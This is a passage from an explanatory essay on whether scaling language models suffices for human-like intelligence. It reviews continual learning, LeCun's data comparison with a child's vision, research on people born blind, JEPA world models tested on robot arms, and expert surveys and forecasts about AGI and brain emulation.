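Several of these methods resemble what brains seem to do. Lin and colleagues store new facts where they will disturb old ones least, as the hippocampus appears to do, but they got the idea from thinking about interference between parameters. Behrouz and colleagues took the idea of learning at different speeds directly from neuroscience. Self-distillation moves what a model can do with an example in its context window into its parameters. This resembles the brain's transfer of memories from a fast store to a slow one, but Shenfeld and colleagues built it on an existing engineering method that trains a student model to match a teacher model.

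In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a design that borrows more from how children and animals learn. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* describes its three parts: one learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third decides how to combine them. Developers now make many of those decisions by hand.

These methods borrow only algorithms from the brain. None of them contains spikes, ion channels or realistic dendrites, and the progress so far is evidence that a network can keep more of what it learns without them. This evidence is not conclusive, because no method yet learns and remembers over years as people do. Most of the retrained models were also small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most experiments involved only a few tasks. Brains may need some of their chemistry to select what to keep, as when dopamine marks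 a memory for later replay, though a machine might need only the selection rule.

### Whether saved text is enough

AI researchers disagree about how serious the gap is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought it would prove easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted, according to Transformer, that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The published experiments don't yet support his prediction, though companies may have better unpublished methods.

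One reason for optimism is that most jobs may not need new parameters. A model can save what it learns as text and read it back when needed. People can check and correct the text, delete something private, or give a copy to another model. In Shenfeld's experiment, a model with the right article in its context window still did slightly better than any retrained model. A language model also has many skills already, so a short instruction may be enough for it to apply them to a new job.

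Lin and colleagues reply that looking things up works much better for facts than for skills. A programmer who has spent a year on a large project recognises a bad design without recalling the mistakes that taught them to. It is hard to know which saved episode a model should retrieve in such a case, and having a thousand episodes is not the same as having the judgement a person draws from them. Lin and colleagues want models to learn from their mistakes as well as store a record of them.

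The Gmail results partly address this, since written advice did improve a skill. Saved text is probably enough when someone can state the lesson and the model can already carry it out. It is much less likely to be enough for abilities that people learn through long practice and can't put into words. A good test would be to give two copies of a model the same unfamiliar job for several months, let both keep notes but only one update its parameters, and compare how much each improved.

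## Evidence on whether senses and a body are needed

People learn many skills by looking at things, handling them and moving around. Training a language model only on text involves none of this. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks this is a basic weakness. His best-known argument compares the amount of data a child takes in through the eyes with the amount of text used to train a model.

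### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun explained the calculation in a 2024 interview, recorded in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A large model trained on about 10¹³ tokens, at 2 bytes each, takes in 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person who read for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through that much text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. LeCun assumed that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

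$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

Both totals have since changed. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in 2026 LeCun put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, and the child's visual data at about the same:

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
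| Child's visual data | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Rate through the eyes that this implies | 20 megabytes a second | 1.7 megabytes a second |
| Child's data as a multiple of the text | 58 | 1 |

The child's lead disappeared mainly because the assumed rate fell by more than 90%. The higher rate is close to Zheng and Meister's upper limit for two optic nerves, so the lower one is probably more realistic.

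Counting bytes also ignores what they contain. By this measure, a child who stared at a blank wall for four years would take in as much as one who explored a house and garden. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that text is highly compressed, because each sentence records something a person noticed or worked out. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but thinks it is full of evidence about how objects move and fall. The calculation is a useful reminder that children take in more than the words they hear, but it can't show that they need this other data.

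### What people born blind know

People who are born blind and have no other disability learn to talk and reason normally, which they could not do if human-like intelligence required 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. Hearing does not replace the missing data, because the two auditory nerves have only about 60,000 fibres between them, compared with about two million in the optic nerves.

People born blind also know a great deal about how things look. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind and a group of sighted people to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed on everything except colour.

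This was surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to describe. If blind people had simply memorised remarks such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Their answers suggested that they worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. They might infer, for instance, that a bat has the texture of a mouse and the shape of a bird.

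In 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted people know about colour. Blind people were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations and made similar predictions about invented objects. Blind people seem to have learned more from conversation about why things have the colours they do than about which colours those are.

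These studies are good evidence that a learner can acquire much visual knowledge without vision. They are weaker evidence that text would be enough, because people born blind can still touch things, move and act. A blind toddler can pick up a cup, feel its weight, drop it and hear it break while a parent says "cup", and then choose what to reach for next. A model trained only on text has no such experience, and no known group of people grows up with none of it.

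### Whether large brains mostly serve the senses

If people can do without sight, a machine might not need an equivalent of the brain areas that process it. Some people go further and argue that most of a large brain serves the senses and muscles. Large animals tend to have large brains even when they aren't especially intelligent, and a blue whale's brain is several times the size of a person's. On this view, the extra tissue processes more sensory data and controls a bigger body, so a system that only reads and writes might need much less computing power than a brain.

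An elephant has roughly 250 billion neurons, and all but about 6 billion are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Many of these neurons may help control the elephant's very dexterous trunk, which would support the argument. But the cerebellum also contributes to thought. Damage to it can impair people's planning and language as well as their movements, so its neurons can't all be counted as serving the body.

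Acute senses do not require a large brain. An eagle sees finer detail than a person does, though its brain is a small fraction of the size. Large animals may have big brains partly because a given weight of brain uses a smaller share of a whale's food than of a mouse's.

In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to speech and Braille. They do better than sighted people on some tests of hearing and memory, but there is no good evidence that their general intelligence is higher, as it might be if vision took up capacity that could otherwise serve reasoning. This is only weak evidence against the argument that most of the brain's size serves the senses and the body, because a region that evolved for vision may not have the right connections to improve reasoning. Still, nobody has shown that the argument is correct, so it can't justify a lower estimate of the computation that intelligence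 needs.

### What models learn about the senses from text

Researchers can use language models to test what can be learned without touch or movement. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and models rated about 4,400 words. Some ratings were for features such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others were for how strongly people experience what the word describes through each sense, or how much they use a part of the body to do it, such as the foot for "kick".

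The models' ratings were closest to people's for features that had little to do with the senses or movement, less close for sensory features, and least close for motor features. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on features related to vision. These models also differed from the text-only ones in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images, though the improvement appeared where images would be expected to help.

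Xu's results suggest that text is a poor source of knowledge about bodily experience, especially movement, which the studies of blind people didn't test. However, a poor match on these ratings doesn't show that a model reasons badly. Someone born without a sense of smell might also misjudge how strongly other people associate a word with smell.

A 2024 experiment produced a better result for text. Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked language models to judge, from written descriptions alone, how similar pairs of colours, musical notes, tastes and other sensations were. The models' answers correlated with people's and reproduced the colour wheel, in which red shades into orange and eventually back through purple to red. GPT-4, which had also trained on images, did not do notably better with colours. The two studies' results may differ because people write a lot about which colours go together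 but seldom describe which muscles they use.

In a 2025 study by Changde Du and colleagues, a text-only model and one that also took images as input picked the odd one out of three objects 4.7 million times. Their choices among 1,854 objects could be accounted for by 66 features, many of which were easy to interpret and similar to those behind people's choices. Both kinds of training can therefore produce broadly human-like categories, though sorting objects does not test whether a model could use those objects.

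Language can also improve a model of vision. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* cites a 2023 study in which adding language to networks trained on images made their internal activity match people's visual representations much better. The advantage of combining language and vision may therefore come partly from what language adds to vision.

### Language as a compressed model of the world

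Gary Lupyan and his co-authors argue in the same paper that language contains a compressed model of the world. A vocabulary consists of thousands of useful distinctions that earlier generations discovered. Almost anyone can learn number words, though very few people could invent them. People who lack them have trouble with exact quantities even if everyone around them uses numbers. On this account, a model that becomes good at predicting text has to learn something about the objects, causes and people that led writers to choose their words.

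Their evidence includes deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language. These children can see, touch and move normally, yet they have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with working out what other people believe. People born blind reason normally, which suggests that lacking language harms reasoning more than lacking sight does. The comparison is imperfect because a child without a shared language also misses much of the teaching and company that other children get.

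Some adults who lose language after a stroke also do worse on reasoning tests that use no words. For example, they may find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are similar in colour. But Varley's patients could still do complicated sums, so the effect of losing language varies. Lupyan and his co-authors expect AI systems trained without language to develop the kinds of intelligence other animals have but to struggle with analogies and other more distinctively human abilities. They suggest testing this by comparing systems trained on language with systems trained on other data.

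LeCun thinks language is too approximate for human-like intelligence. He told Fridman that people can imagine turning a water bottle 90 degrees without using words, and that they plan most physical tasks similarly. He believes intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, but says that reality could be simulated, so on his view a machine would not need a physical body.

The argument from compression is most convincing for subjects people write about. People have written millions of pages explaining what inflation is, but few about how hard to grip a full paper cup. A larger collection of text may not fill such gaps, because most people have no reason to write these things down.

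### The case for a body

Physical experience may help people learn to drive. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that a learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours at the wheel to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner covers 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven more than 130,000 times as far. The learner has also spent years moving through the world. But a Waymo car has sensors and moves too, which suggests that a body alone does not make a system learn quickly.

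*Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter, calls for brain models with feedback from a moving body. It points out that even the relay station between the eyes and the visual cortex gets most of its input from sources other than the eyes. It also describes a video of a dead trout whose flexible body moves upstream by itself in the swirling water behind a rock.

The trout example is a useful caution for neuroscientists, who might otherwise look for the cause of the movement in the fish's brain. It matters less for language models and could even count in their favour, because if a body produces some of its own movement, a system that never has to move needs neither the body's contribution nor the nerve signals that would control it.

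The need for feedback is a more serious argument for a body, but a system can get feedback without one. A language model can run a program, read the error message and try again. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned what each key did by pressing it and looking at the result. This kind of feedback doesn't include physical sensations such as the weight of a cup, so it may not be enough for physical skills. *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026) reports that a team led by neuroscientists at the University of Southern California thinks a sense of embodiment would also improve AI's reasoning and safety.

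### Predicting abstract states

LeCun left Meta to start AMI, a company that builds world models. He wants them to predict abstract descriptions of a scene instead of words or pixels. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video.

A model that predicts pixels tends to produce a blur. Suppose a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, and a pixel has the value 1 where the ball is and 0 elsewhere. If the model always predicts left, its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so it averages 1. If it predicts 0.5 in both places, its error is always 0.5. Training therefore favours a faint ball on each side, even though the real ball only goes one way.

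LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) compares it with the law that relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature. The law predicts well because it ignores the positions of individual molecules. Similarly, a JEPA model should learn to leave out details it could never predict, such as the pattern of a carpet not yet in view.

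Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a version for video at Meta. During training, software hides parts of a clip, and the network predicts an abstract description of the hidden parts. In simplified form, training reduces

$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(x)) - E'(y) \rVert$$

where $x$ is the clip with parts hidden, $y$ is the full clip, $E$ is an encoder that turns video into lists of numbers, and $P$ is the predictor. The network could cheat by giving every clip the same description, which would make prediction trivial. To prevent this, the target comes from $E'$, a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly.

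The encoder had about a billion parameters and trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. If understanding the physical world depended mainly on the amount of visual data, the encoder should understand it far better than a child does.

### Tests on robots

Assran and colleagues then trained a second network to predict how a robot arm's movements would change the scene, using less than 62 hours of video from other laboratories. Given a picture of the goal, the system generates 800 possible movements, predicts the abstract state each would lead to, and favours the movements whose predicted states are closest to the goal. After 10 rounds of refinement, the arm moves and the system plans again.

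The researchers tried it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with 10 attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
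| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The figures are rough because there were so few attempts. For example, 16 successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 56% to 94%. The researchers also helped the system. For the last two tasks they gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

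In one laboratory, Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, a model that generates video. With Cosmos, the robot never succeeded in picking up an object and placing it, and planning each movement took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. This supports LeCun's claim that abstract prediction is more practical for planning. But Cosmos was so slow that it evaluated only 80 movements at a time, a tenth as many as V-JEPA 2, and the researchers knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

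The experiment also suggests that a learner may not need much experience of acting. After the network had trained on a vast amount of video, 62 hours of robot data were enough to connect what it had learned to simple movements, without any sense of touch. This kind of learning can also be combined with language. Assran and colleagues connected the video encoder to a language model, and the combination answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size.

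*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) described a successor with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 types of robot. It plans from a single picture of the goal, even when the task is to pick up an object and place it. On a real robot arm, larger models succeeded more often. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

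Zholus and colleagues also found that prediction errors fell in a regular way as they used more computation for training, so they could forecast how well a larger model would do. LeCun's approach therefore seems to benefit from scaling much as language models do. He disagrees with the developers of language models mainly about what a network should learn to predict.

The choice of abstract description still matters a great deal. The team got predictable improvement with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, but not with the original V-JEPA 2. According to *JEPA-WAM* (2026), the newer encoder represents more clearly where things are in a scene. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) cautions that predicting abstract features does not guarantee that a network captures physical quantities or ignores irrelevant textures.

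So far, these robots have done simple tasks such as reaching, grasping and moving objects. Their results are good evidence that learning from video helps machines act in the physical world, but little evidence that a language model needs the same training to reason about law or mathematics, which people born blind can do.

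## What experts expect

LeCun's doubts about language models are common among AI researchers, though many would choose a different solution. Opinion surveys are weaker evidence than experiments, because an opinion is only as good as the reasons for it, but they can show which alternatives to scaling specialists take seriously.

### The AAAI survey

The most widely quoted result comes from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote most of the report. The panel also asked the society's wider community how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that 76% of 475 respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very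 unlikely".

Far fewer than 475 people probably answered that question, because respondents chose which themes to comment on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a body. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 110 to 200 people. Those who answered may also have had a special interest in the subject. For example, 74% of those who answered the questions about AI with a body said the topic was relevant to their own research.

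The wording of the question is a bigger problem. "Current AI approaches" could mean only larger networks trained on more text, or it could also include training with rewards and the reasoning models that were new when the panel worked, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Respondents who chose "unlikely" might still have given scaling a one-in-four chance.

Since then, Astra has mastered games that ARC Prize expected to require new capabilities. This weakens the case for the majority view but does not refute it. Astra's developers used other kinds of training as well as scale, and nobody has shown that any system can do everything a person can. Respondents could still be right if they meant that larger networks and more text would not be enough.

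Nobody seems to have repeated AAAI's question in 2026. The closest recent survey is from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, which asked about 350 experts whether only a few countries and companies would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035. Of these experts, 46% expected this and 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of others. CFR thinks the first group expects scaling to keep working, which would keep development expensive, while the second expects cheaper methods. That is plausible, but someone could also expect concentration because of export controls on chips. Even if CFR is right, scaling could keep improving models without ever making them human-like.

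### Adding symbols and rules

Many of the researchers AAAI surveyed want to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, an older approach in which programmers write facts and logical rules. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. Respondents also estimated the minimum share of symbolic methods needed for human-level reasoning. About 25% put it at three-quarters or more, 37% at around half, and 38% at a quarter or less.

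Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) gives an example of how combining a neural network with a symbolic program can reduce the data needed for training. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, built a system in which the neural network recognises objects in a picture and the symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says a neural network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the combined system needs 70,000. With 7,000 examples, the combined system reaches 92%.

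Rules work well in this simple world, which has a few kinds of object. They are much harder to write for everyday life, where they have many exceptions. Sutton told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part is "probably a mistake", and LeCun has called such methods "incompatible" with how neural networks learn.

It is also unclear what "50% symbolic" would mean for a system. Astra wrote and ran its own route-finding program for a maze game, so a neural network can produce symbolic tools. A respondent could count that as evidence for either side. People do something similar when they work out a sum on paper, since the brain is a network of neurons and the written symbols are outside it.

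### LeCun and Sutskever

LeCun predicts that making language models larger will not be enough to produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). His main reason is that text leaves out too much of the physical world. He proposes instead a network that learns from video to predict abstract states.

Sutskever's doubts carry some weight because he helped establish scaling. In 2012 he worked on AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success persuaded many researchers to build larger ones. Transformer quotes him as calling 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and saying that the field now has to return to research, "just with big computers". He argues that models are already so large that progress depends on new ideas.

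Sutskever's main reason, which he gave in a 2025 interview with Patel, is that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorising every technique, and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, because whatever made 100 hours enough will help with other work too. His argument is about how people learn, and it fits the evidence that children need far less language than models do. But a model that needs this much practice can still be very useful, especially if its developers can train it as heavily on everything else.

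### Hinton on digital learning

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, reached a different conclusion. *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a sceptic's essay in Noema, describes him as a long-standing advocate of neural networks as an alternative to symbolic AI. For decades he expected that making networks more like brains would make them better, but in 2023 he said he had changed his mind, and that digital networks might already learn in a better way than brains do.

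One of his reasons is that digital models can share what they learn. A developer can run a thousand identical copies of a model, let each learn from different data, and then average the changes to their parameters, so that every copy benefits from what all of them learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to explain things to one another in words. A model with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each holds 8 trillion bits. At the 39 bits a second that Zheng and Meister give for speech, conveying that many would take

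$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{39} \approx 2 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 6,500 years. Most of those bits would not be new knowledge, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But even if only one bit in 10,000 were new, a person would have to talk without a break for about eight months.

Hinton also points out that language models know far more facts than any person, although they have around a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He suspects that backpropagation is better than the brain's learning method at packing knowledge into a limited number of connections. The brain has many connections but little experience to learn from. A person who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds in which to set 100 trillion synapses, or 40,000 synapses per second. Brains may therefore have evolved to learn as much as possible from limited experience.

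If Hinton is right, copying how the brain learns could make a machine worse at absorbing huge amounts of text. His argument supports doing without a detailed model of the brain more than the others do. But although it explains why models can know so much, it gives no reason to expect them to learn from a few examples as well as people do.

### What neuroscience may still offer

Other researchers think AI still has something to learn from brains. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) doubted that scaling alone would be enough and called for more basic research across neuroscience and AI. The 27 authors included LeCun, Bengio, Marblestone and David Sussillo, a neuroscientist who has also worked at Google and Meta. They wanted AI researchers to borrow principles from brains, which does not require copying a whole brain.

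Sussillo, who has himself moved between neuroscience and AI, returned to the subject in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, an essay for The Transmitter on how the two fields diverged and where they might meet again. An analysis of citations on the same site found that the connection between the fields is growing but narrow, and consists largely of shared tools. A commentary replied that citations don't capture the ideas people bring when they move from one field to the other.

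### Whether brain emulation will come first

All these sceptics propose other learning systems, added rules or ideas borrowed from the brain, but none says AI developers should wait for a detailed model of a human brain. Forecasters also expect little from that route. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), 434 forecasters put the chance at 1.3%. They evidently disagree with Hanson, who argued that it may be easier to replace brain cells than to replace everything a whole brain does.

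The 98.7% covers any kind of AI other than brain emulation, not only language models. It may mostly reflect timing. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) gave an estimate of November 2073, so a forecaster who expects human-level AI before then would bet against emulation. Such a bet gives little evidence about whether intelligence needs the brain's detail.

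Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists when the first brain emulations would exist. To count, an emulation had to behave so much like the original that nobody could tell them apart. These are the median answers from a survey with 312 respondents:

| Animal | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
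| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates are rough because respondents had to choose from a short list of years, with nothing between 2095 and 2125. Other writers are more optimistic. Muir (2026), who works for the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, writes that human brain emulation might happen in our lifetime, and Asimov Press expects it within a few decades. Some earlier forecasts of emulation were much too early, such as Markram's claim that he could simulate a human brain within 10 years.

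### How much detail memory needs

The survey also found that about 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than molecular details. This gives some support to the idea that a simple network could be enough, because a language model's parameters resemble connection strengths more than any other part of the brain.

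The experts agreed less than it seems, though. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what a scientist would have to measure to read a memory from a preserved brain, a majority included the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. The two answers may be compatible, because a scientist might need to identify molecules at a synapse to work out its strength, while a machine could store that strength as a number.

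Respondents gave a median probability of 40% that a preserved brain would contain enough information to build an emulation with the original animal's memories, if researchers also had recordings from other animals of the same species. The median rose to 62% if the recordings came from the same animal. The median was 41% on the easier question of whether scientists could recover at least some memories from a preserved brain, but respondents split into two groups, with answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

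The researchers received replies from only 12% of the memory specialists they contacted and 7% of a broader group from a computational neuroscience conference. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably did not especially attract emulation enthusiasts. One of the researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in brain preservation. The questions were also about recovering a particular animal's memories, and a machine can be intelligent without having another being's memories.

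### Who gains from which answer

People who run AI companies are generally more optimistic than academics and have more to gain from optimism. Fortune points out that predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and power. But sceptics have interests too. LeCun and Sutskever both run companies looking for alternatives. About two-thirds of AAAI's respondents worked mainly in universities, which can't afford to train the largest models and would benefit if other methods mattered more. Francesca Rossi, who chaired the panel, works at IBM, which backs combining neural networks with symbolic methods. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, she says that models need "to truly understand, not just predict".

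These interests don't make anyone wrong, and the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Few people who build the largest models seem to be relying on size alone. *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a collection of remarks by AI researchers, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling and the rest into new ideas. In the same collection, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that "it's hard to know what we need".

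### The record of earlier forecasts

AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people are not very firmly based, since they moved by 13 years in about one year. Researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were asked in large surveys when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance of this by about 2061, and in 2022 by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the date moved to 2047. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the new ones gave similar answers, so a change in who took part does not explain the shift.

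Many experts have also expected progress to be slower than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and forecasters with strong track records, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Optimists' predictions have also been too early at times. Amodei said AGI "could come as early as 2026", though a claim worded this cautiously is hard to prove wrong.

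These errors are mostly about the speed of progress, so they don't refute the view that scaling alone is insufficient. Much of the unexpected progress came after developers added new kinds of training, as that view would predict. But researchers who expected each missing ability to require a major breakthrough have often overestimated how much had to change. There is good experimental evidence for their doubts about lasting memory and learning from little data, but their estimates of how hard those problems will be to solve deserve much less confidence.
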